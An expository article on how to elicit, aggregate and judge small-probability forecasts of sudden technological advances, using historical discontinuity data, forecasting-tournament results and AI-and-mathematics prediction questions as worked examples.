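# Eliciting and scoring low-probability forecasts of near-term technological discontinuities

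## What a one-percent forecast of a sudden technological advance claims

A technological discontinuity is an advance that delivers at once what the earlier trend would have taken many years to deliver. Such advances are rare, so anyone preparing for a particular one has to work with a small probability, typically between 0.1 and 10 percent, that it will happen within the next few years. Research on these forecasts covers how to get the probabilities from people, how to check them, and how decision-makers should use them. It draws on forecasting tournaments, expert panels, betting markets and the history of technology.

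For example, two users of the forecasting website Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa, asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether this would happen before July 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one of them at that time. In about November 2024, some seven months before the deadline, the median forecast from 73 people was 1 percent.

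Someone who answers 1 percent is claiming that the advance is 99 times as likely not to happen by the deadline as to happen. About one in a hundred such forecasts should come true. This is more precise than "almost certainly not", which could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million.

The answer allows that the feat is possible and covers only the period before the question's deadline. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a stricter test, requiring the system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Yet the 18 people who answered gave about a 27 percent chance of this happening before 2030. A constant chance of 1 percent every seven or eight months would add up to only about 8 percent by then. The two groups of forecasters differ, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but anyone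 who held both views must have expected the chance to rise over time.

Members of a group can disagree widely even when their median forecast is 1 percent. The 73 answers had a median of 1 percent but a mean of 2.8 percent. If every answer counts equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 4.6 percent.

The deadline passed without an AI system producing a solution. Then, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine reported the result the same day in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge,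 working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

None of this refutes the 1 percent forecast, which covered only the months before July 2025. The missed deadline is only weak evidence for it, because someone who had said 10 percent would also have given a 90 percent chance that nothing would happen. It is also unclear whether a mathematician working with Claude, as in the two later proofs, would count as "an AI system" solving a problem. Forecasters settle such questions in advance with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event happened.

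### Jumps, horizons and base rates

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

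By this measure, nuclear weapons represented about seven thousand years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. A ceramic superconductor of 1987 represented 140 years of progress in the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. Some famous advances do not qualify. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, fell short of a ten-year jump in error rate, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition data to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Whether an advance qualifies also depends on the metric chosen. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosive energy cheaper.

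Forecasters use solving a Millennium Prize problem as a stand-in for a sudden advance, which makes the outcome easier to settle. But progress on such a problem has no scale, so it is unclear how many years of ordinary progress a solution would represent.

Near-term forecasts cover horizons from a few months to about five years, so a probability means little unless its horizon is stated. A 1 percent chance each year amounts to a 4.9 percent chance over five years, while a 1 percent chance over five years is about 0.2 percent a year.

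Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, per year or per case. Across the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, large jumps that clearly broke with the past occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent per trend per year, or 1.4 percent per new data point. These two rates differ by more than a factor of ten, so a forecaster has to know which one fits the question. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

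### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities of events and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 events, about three of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely breakthroughs from unlikely ones. If ten of 1,000 possible breakthroughs will occur, a forecaster who gives each one a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ten will happen. A second forecaster gives 5 percent to each of a group of 160 that contains eight of the ten, and about 0.24 percent to each of the other 840. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful. Evaluations that measure only calibration can even favour the first. *Pitfalls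 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that, on questions with a low prior probability, repeating the base rate gives better calibration than a real attempt at prediction.

Comparing calibrated forecasts can also reveal information that none of them gives alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which two experts forecast an event over 270 days. Expert 1 gives it a chance of 1/3 on each of the first 180 days and 2/3 on each of the last 90. Expert 2 gives it 2/3 on each of the first 90 days and 1/3 on each of the last 180. Because both are calibrated, the event must happen 60 times in the first 180 days and 60 times in the first 90. All 60 therefore fall in the first 90 days, and the event never happens from day 91 to day 180, when both experts give it a chance of 1/3.

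### Percentage points and ratios

A probability of 1 percent is ten times a probability of 0.1 percent, though the two differ by less than one percentage point. This ratio is easier to see when an event's probability p is written as odds, p/(1−p), or as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The table shows both, along with the expected harm (probability multiplied by loss) from an event that would cost $1 billion.

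| Probability | Odds | Log odds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | $1 million |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | $10 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | $100 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | $500 million |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | $600 million |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1 to 1 percent is more than five times as large as the step from 50 to 60 percent.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss. Its action threshold, the probability at which it just pays for itself, is 0.5 percent. The precaution is therefore worth buying at 1 percent but not at 0.1 percent, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points. Moving from 50 to 60 percent would not change the decision. Percentage points matter for measuring how much expected harm a policy removes. Lowering the risk from 60 to 50 percent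 saves $100 million in expectation, while lowering it from 1 to 0.1 percent saves $9 million.

The economist Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes the same distinction in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Experts in the field put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, and skilled generalists put it at about 0.3 percent, so their estimates of expected damage differ tenfold. But someone who wants to bring a risk below 5 percent needs to know its absolute level. For a broader AI catastrophe, the experts' estimate of 12 percent is above 5 percent, while the generalists' estimate of 2 percent is already below it. Karger advises working through a decision with both groups' numbers and being less sure of the answer if it changes.

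### Why small chances are hard to judge

People learn to forecast from results, and rare events provide few. According to Karger, most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability is between 20 and 80 percent. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to each of 50 unrelated events has a 61 percent chance of seeing none of them happen, even if every forecast is exactly right. If the true chance of each event were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 95 percent. The most likely result in either case is that no event happens. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, but the rule cannot make up for the lack of events.

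Each technological jump is also partly unique. Before 2026, AI systems had only failed on Millennium problems, but those systems were much weaker than the one that succeeded. Inside knowledge did not help much in predicting the success. OpenAI put its new model to work on all six open problems on 1 September 2026, a week before it announced the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

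People usually treat small chances as zero, but they tend to give a possibility too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking disturbs what the researcher wants to measure. A survey on an obscure breakthrough may therefore lead respondents to overestimate a chance they would otherwise have ignored.

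*The Psychology of Tail Events*, by the economist Nicholas Barberis, separates two steps that this pattern combines. People first estimate the chance of a rare event and then decide how much weight to give it. They may judge a chance of 0.001 to be 0.002, and then act as though it were higher still. The second distortion can occur even when people know the exact odds. Many prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, and would also pay $5 to avoid a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. Barberis considers the first distortion a mistake but is less sure about the second, which may be a preference.

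People can overestimate or underestimate the probability of a rare event, and Barberis suggests that both errors may come from judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall an instance. Plane crashes get heavy coverage, so people overestimate how likely they are. Before 2008, few people could remember conditions like those of 2005 or 2006 leading to a full financial crisis, and most thought a crisis was very unlikely. In laboratory studies, people who learned about a gamble by sampling it also gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many of them never drew one.

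This evidence comes from gambles, causes of death and financial markets, so applying it to technology is an inference. Forecasters may neglect the chance of a technological jump with no close precedent and exaggerate the chance of one that fills the news.

### Who makes the forecasts

Four kinds of forecaster supply most of the numbers.

- Domain experts work in or study the field in question. One standing panel on AI has more than 330 of them, among them computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.
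- Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers chose for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.
- Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.
- AI systems search for information on a question and produce a probability themselves, often by combining the answers of several models.

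The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament performed about equally on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

AI systems have come close to matching the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison came from a single exercise in 2024. In a direct contest in early 2026, Metaculus found that its ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best bots, but chance could easily explain the difference. This result is a poor guide to skill at forecasting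 events that happen one time in a hundred, because a third of the yes-or-no questions in the wider bot tournament resolved Yes.

People who use a 1 percent forecast can err by dismissing a real possibility or by raising repeated false alarms. Suppose an office tracks 100 unrelated possible breakthroughs, each with a true 1 percent chance of happening within five years. If its staff treat every one as impossible, they will be right about 99 of them on average, but they will have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one. If they announce every one as imminent, they can expect to be wrong about 99 of them, and most people will stop listening to them.

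## Defining the event and finding a starting probability

Forecasters need a written definition of a technological discontinuity before they can assign it a probability. The definition must specify the feat, the threshold for success, the deadline, who will judge the result, and how much human help the technology may have. If any of these is vague, people who think they disagree about a technology may be forecasting different events. Once the event is clear, past cases can supply a starting probability.

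### Writing a question that can be settled

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the question's full wording. The answer is Yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI, and No otherwise.

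The threshold is simple here, because a proof either solves the problem or does not. A question about a measured quantity needs a numerical threshold, which can be set using the years-of-progress measure. Before the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity was rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts. A question about a 100-year jump would have needed a threshold roughly 41 kelvins above the trend.

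Help from AI is harder to define. Under the LEAP criteria, it is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) found that forecasters still interpreted the phrase differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count anything that meaningfully sped up research, while those with low forecasts tended to apply a stricter test. The written criteria favour the stricter test, but nobody can rerun the research without the AI, so forecasters also have to guess how the panel would vote on something it cannot observe.

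The deadline and the judge caused more trouble. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) awards the prize only if an approved outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, told the Forecasting Research Institute that this rule made an award by the 2027 deadline almost impossible. The solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and the Clay Institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two years were up. Mayland gave a probability of 2 percent, while the experts' median was 10 percent.

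A proof published by the end of 2028 could still qualify in time for 2030, so many forecasters who gave low probabilities overstated the rule's effect when they thought it made that date almost impossible as well. The institute would have to decide quickly, though, as its only award so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared.

The two-year rule may not even apply. The LEAP criteria call for a credible report of a solution and do not mention the award of a prize, so a public statement might be enough. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) would be hard to classify under these criteria. The institute says the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is of "enormous historic significance", but it expects that getting from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Readers could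 disagree about whether this is a report that a solution exists or a decision to wait.

A forecaster answering such a question has to multiply the chance of the feat by the chance that the judge then confirms it in time. Someone who thought a proof had a 20 percent chance of appearing by the deadline, and a 10 percent chance of then being confirmed in time, would answer 2 percent. A reader who took that 2 percent as the forecaster's probability that AI will produce the proof in time would be wrong by a factor of ten. Question writers can avoid this by applying the deadline to the release of the proof and giving the judge several more years to rule on it.

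They also need a plan for missing evidence. If a question defaults to No, it resolves the same way whether the technology fails or the judge says nothing. For a question about how many scientific papers engage with AI, the LEAP organisers will instead repeat the study behind the baseline figure, or pay someone else to, if nobody has updated it by the end of January 2031.

A definition taken from another organization can change before the forecast deadline. Another LEAP question concerned ride-hailing trips in cars at "SAE Level 4", a level of automation defined by an engineering society. Mayland checked how stable the definition had been, because a revision could change the answer even if the cars stayed the same.

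### Different questions about the same feat

Several Metaculus questions concern AI and the Millennium problems, and their forecasts differ widely. The question by clearthis and Caracoa, with a July 2025 deadline, drew a median forecast of 1 percent. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) concerns a race between AI and human mathematicians, and in November 2025 its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38 percent chance of winning. That forecast is little evidence about timing, because AI could be the likely winner of a race that nobody finishes for decades.

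The question that requires independent work and publication in a journal is less strict in one respect, because a proof that the problem is undecidable (that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor disprove the statement) also counts. At one point the median date on Metaculus was December 2035.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude shows how these details matter. Williams reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code instead of a conventional paper. At that point it met neither the independence nor the journal condition on Metaculus. It could still count as substantial assistance for LEAP once the Clay Institute had reported it.

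### What past jumps show

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster counts. The most detailed one for technological jumps is the AI Impacts collection, by Katja Grace and colleagues. It contains 38 trends from 21 case studies, on subjects ranging from ship size to syphilis deaths. The researchers usually modeled the earlier progress in a trend as linear or exponential.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred. Many came from patchy records in which almost any new point would look surprising, so Grace's team judged case by case whether a jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Fourteen of the 39 large jumps met this test. Those 14 came from ten events, each of which the paper describes.

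| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
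| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
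| Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which is roughly 400 years of progress if ships grow linearly or exponentially. But the warships Grace used for comparison had followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and on that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years of progress.

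Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time and that nobody had wanted one because it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

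AI Impacts found large jumps most often in trends that measure only one desirable feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Jumps occurred in 11 of these 16 trends, counting those that were not clearly distinct from the past trend. None occurred in the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. Six trends is a small sample, but a forecaster should hesitate to apply the overall frequency to a question about practical usefulness.

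The largest problem is still that the trends were chosen because they looked likely to jump. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large jump that clearly broke with the past, but the sample consisted of technologies that someone had already suspected of jumping and that had passed a first check.

To reduce this bias, Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in discontinuities. Sempere judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, and that 12 of those (24 percent of the sample) were big. If a third of the 12 would meet the stricter AI Impacts standard, which is a guess, that leaves four, or 8 percent. The list is less biased, but the judgements are rougher because they rest mostly on Wikipedia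 articles. Sempere also suspected that an interest in discontinuities might lead to overcounting them.

### From a yearly rate to a five-year forecast

To use a historical rate, a forecaster has to convert it to the question's horizon. If an event has the same chance h of happening each year (a constant hazard), its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Conversely, a probability P over T years implies a yearly hazard of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). A 5 percent chance over five years is therefore about 1.02 percent a year. Dividing by five gives almost the same answer here, but it is inaccurate for larger probabilities. A 50 percent chance over five years is 12.9 percent a year, while dividing by five gives 10 percent.

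The formula also shows how a forecast should shrink as its deadline approaches. If nothing has happened halfway through the five years and nobody has learned anything relevant, the original 5 percent should fall to about 2.5 percent.

Small probabilities also add up across technologies. If 38 independent trends each have a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump per year, the chance of at least one large jump in five years is 17 percent.

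Applied to the historical studies, the same formula gives very different starting points.

| How the past cases are counted | Yearly rate | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years of all trends pooled | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends' own rates | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sempere, any technology | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sempere, technologies that jump at some point | 1% | 4.9% |
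| AI Impacts, per data point, if one arrives each year | 1.4% | 6.8% |

The highest figure is almost 70 times the lowest. The pooled AI Impacts rate is low mainly because a few records cover thousands of years with little data. Sempere's figures also depend heavily on the starting date. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years (about 0.1 percent a year) when counted from the first mention of each technology, and 88 years (about 1 percent a year) when counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later.

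The 88-year average covers only technologies that did jump. To account for those that didn't, Sempere multiplied the 1 percent annual chance by the chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump, about 10 percent. This again gives 0.1 percent a year.

### Events that have never happened

When an event has never happened, its observed rate is zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. Laplace's rule of succession gives a nonzero estimate. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes, this becomes 1/(n + 2), and the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

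In mid-2025, AI systems had gone 25 years without solving a Millennium Prize Problem. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/27, or 3.7 percent, that one would do so in the following year and 5/31, or 16 percent, in the following five. But for most of those 25 years, no AI system could plausibly have solved one. A forecaster who counts only the last three years gets 5/9, or 56 percent, for the next five.

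The rule is this sensitive because it assumes that, before any trials, every long-run frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This implies a 50 percent chance of success on the first trial, which is far too high for a rare technological jump. A forecaster can instead start from a base rate and decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the base rate is 1 percent a year and gets as much weight as 100 years of observation. After 25 more years without the event, the estimate becomes 1/125, or 0.8 percent a year.

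### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters can derive very different base rates from a single past success. Many of the LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. That rate is 4 percent a year, or about 18 percent over five years. Mayland rejected this base rate because most of the problems are much older than the prize, and put their average age at roughly 100 years. That makes one solution in about 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of at least one solution is about 0.9 percent a year, or 4 percent over five years.

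The longer record is also biased. The Clay Institute chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not contain a success. Hard problems that mathematicians solved in the 1950s never reached the list. Mayland's count therefore understates how often problems of this difficulty are solved. Both counts also include solutions found with or without AI.

A base rate should count the same thing as the question. For the ride-hailing question, LEAP told forecasters that driverless cars had provided 0.27 percent of US trips in late 2024. Mayland noticed that the figure covered only Waymo, but the answer would depend on every company.

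A forecaster who can't choose between two classes can take a weighted average of their probabilities. Weighting the 0.5 percent and 4.9 percent figures in the table equally gives 2.7 percent. Most of that comes from the higher figure, so most of the effort should go into deciding how much weight to give it.

### When the chance is rising

A constant hazard is wrong when a technology is visibly approaching a threshold. Grace gives the first transatlantic flight as an example. Aeroplanes were gaining speed more quickly than ships, but this could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, the record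 jumped in 1919, when an aeroplane crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

The ballistic missile was similar. It has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only by starting out very fast. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the AI Impacts record before the missile flew at 288 knots. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a large jump once rockets had enough range, with only the date uncertain. A starting probability for 1957 based on an average over several centuries would have been far too low.

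In such cases the forecaster estimates a separate hazard for each year, multiplies together the yearly chances that the event does not happen, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 percent and doubles every year, reaching 3.2 percent in the fifth. The chance of the event within five years is then 6.1 percent, and about half of that comes from the last year. A constant hazard of 0.2 percent would give about 1 percent.

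This method needs a trend that measures the distance to the threshold, as range in miles did for aeroplanes. LEAP forecasters who gave high probabilities pointed to rapid progress on mathematics benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those who gave low probabilities replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career. The trend was real, but nobody knew what score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem, so it was a reason to raise the hazard but didn't show by how much.

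Sometimes the trend gives no warning of a discontinuity. A 1957 theory of superconductivity seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later researchers found another that superconducted above 90 kelvins.

### When the argument may be wrong

A forecaster who trusted the 1957 theory could have given high-temperature superconductors a probability close to zero. But that number would have been conditional on the theory being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

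P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument implies that an event has a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound. If it is unsound, the event has a 5 percent chance. The sound case contributes about 0.0001 percent to the total probability and the unsound case contributes 0.05 percent. The total is therefore about 0.05 percent, roughly 500 times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the one-in-a-million calculation more precise would barely change the answer.

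It is hard to estimate how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. A trend model that a forecaster builds in an afternoon is probably less reliable than a published paper.

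To make it easier to estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. If each part is 99 percent likely to be good enough, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 97 percent chance of being sound.

When an argument gives an event a probability of one in a million, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, doubt could just as well lower a probability as raise it. It lowers the estimate, for example, when the argument makes an event almost certain.

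Another objection is that the correction can never end, because any argument could contain an error. A second, independent argument can make this problem smaller. If two arguments both give a probability of one in a million, and each has a separate 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. The total probability of the event then falls from about 0.05 percent to about 0.0006 percent, provided that one sound argument is enough to justify the low number. Two arguments that rely on the same theory would not reduce the total this much, because one mistake could invalidate both.

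The least certain number is usually the chance of the event if the argument fails, and a base rate can help estimate it. Replacing 5 percent with the 0.5 percent five-year rate from the AI Impacts averages lowers the single-argument total to about 0.005 percent. The choice of reference class therefore matters even for someone who began with a detailed technical argument.

The correction matters less for larger probabilities. In the same example, an initial estimate of 10 percent would fall only to 9.95 percent. But the correction can still matter at the bottom of the 0.1 to 10 percent range. If a trend model gives 0.1 percent but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the event's probability would be 5 percent, the corrected forecast is about 0.6 percent.

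## Asking for small probabilities and combining the answers

Forecasters can start from a base rate, but adjusting it takes judgement, and the number they report depends partly on the format of the question. People often give inconsistent answers when asked to express the same belief as a percentage, as odds and as a date. Anyone who surveys several forecasters also has to combine their answers into one probability, and common formulas can produce results that differ by a factor of 35 from the same five small numbers.

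### Percentages, odds, comparisons and dates

Many surveys ask for a probability as a percentage. If the form accepts only whole numbers, someone who believes the probability is 0.2 percent has to answer either 0 or 1 percent, which is five times too high. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche judgements in Scotland, used a slider of this kind and warns that the slider may make low answers harder to give, especially on a phone.

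Allowing decimals does not remove the problem. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect" in which people overestimate small probabilities because, when the true value is close to 0, their errors fall mostly on the side nearer 50 percent. People also use percentages loosely. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, discussed the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then, as Karger recalled, put the chance at perhaps 15 percent.

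Asking people to mark probabilities on a drawn scale can also introduce errors. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts marked probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt the line gave them very little guidance, and when they put several marks on the same line, they seemed to space them so that they looked attractive.

A "1 in N" question lets forecasters give a probability as small as they like, but its weakness is that a larger N means a smaller chance. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. It suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1 percent, but advises against comparing frequencies with different denominators. Asking "in how many cases out of 10,000?" would avoid both decimals and changing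 denominators.

Frequency questions may also lower the answers. In the avalanche study, they produced lower averages than percentage questions in some cases, whether people thought of 100 slopes or 100 days. One possible reason is that people picture the event first and then spread it over the 100 slopes or days. But the median answers at the five danger levels ranged from 5 to 90 percent, so the study provides little evidence about chances of one in a thousand. Format also affects how people read a risk. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a survey of 2,500 people, participants rated the same risk of death differently when it was shown as a percentage than when it was shown as a frequency. The ratings differed at all five risk levels tested, most of all at 5 percent.

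To give a probability as a frequency, a forecaster has to imagine a population of similar cases. The medical experts were estimating probabilities for a cancer that is rare in the Netherlands, and they found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with the right combination of characteristics. This is even harder for a forecaster asked about a new kind of battery, because a hundred similar cases don't exist. The medical experts also tried lotteries, in which a person compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds. They found many of the lotteries hard to imagine, and the method took too long for the thousands of probabilities the project needed.

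Another approach is to ask for the order of magnitude before the exact number. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggested that respondents choose a band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it. If someone can't narrow that band, its geometric mean, about 0.32 percent, can serve as the estimate.

The support for this method is indirect. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) examined eleven datasets in which people estimated yearly deaths from as many as 41 causes, whose true frequencies spanned five orders of magnitude. It concludes that noise as large as that in the estimates would leave the rough location of a belief intact but destroy finer detail. That favours getting the rough location right first. The noise may be smaller when people report their own beliefs than when they recall death rates.

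Comparing an unfamiliar risk with a known one gives people a reference point. When Karger tried this with Rodriguez, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison reduced the error from at least twentyfold to less than twofold. This is a single anecdote, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average.

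A survey can also fix the probability and ask for the date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, sometimes asked for the year by which an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened, and sometimes for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two kinds of question are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every prediction, and the paper averaged them.

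Date questions, which fix a probability and ask for the year it will be reached, are a poor way to get small near-term probabilities unless one of the fixed probabilities is itself small. Suppose a forecaster gives an advance a 10 percent chance of arriving within 15 years. If the hazard is constant, the chance over the first five years is 3.5 percent. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is 1.2 percent. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 1 percent would make it unnecessary to guess how the hazard changes over time.

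### The extinction survey

The largest effect of wording comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes. For comparison, the researchers asked 912 college graduates recruited through the survey platform Prolific the same questions. The graduates answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

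The researchers later gave the same group a new version. It began with ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss coming up tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. Respondents then filled in X to complete a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters, in percent | Experts, in percent | Public, in percent | Public, 1 in X with examples |
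|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median probability estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction by AI.

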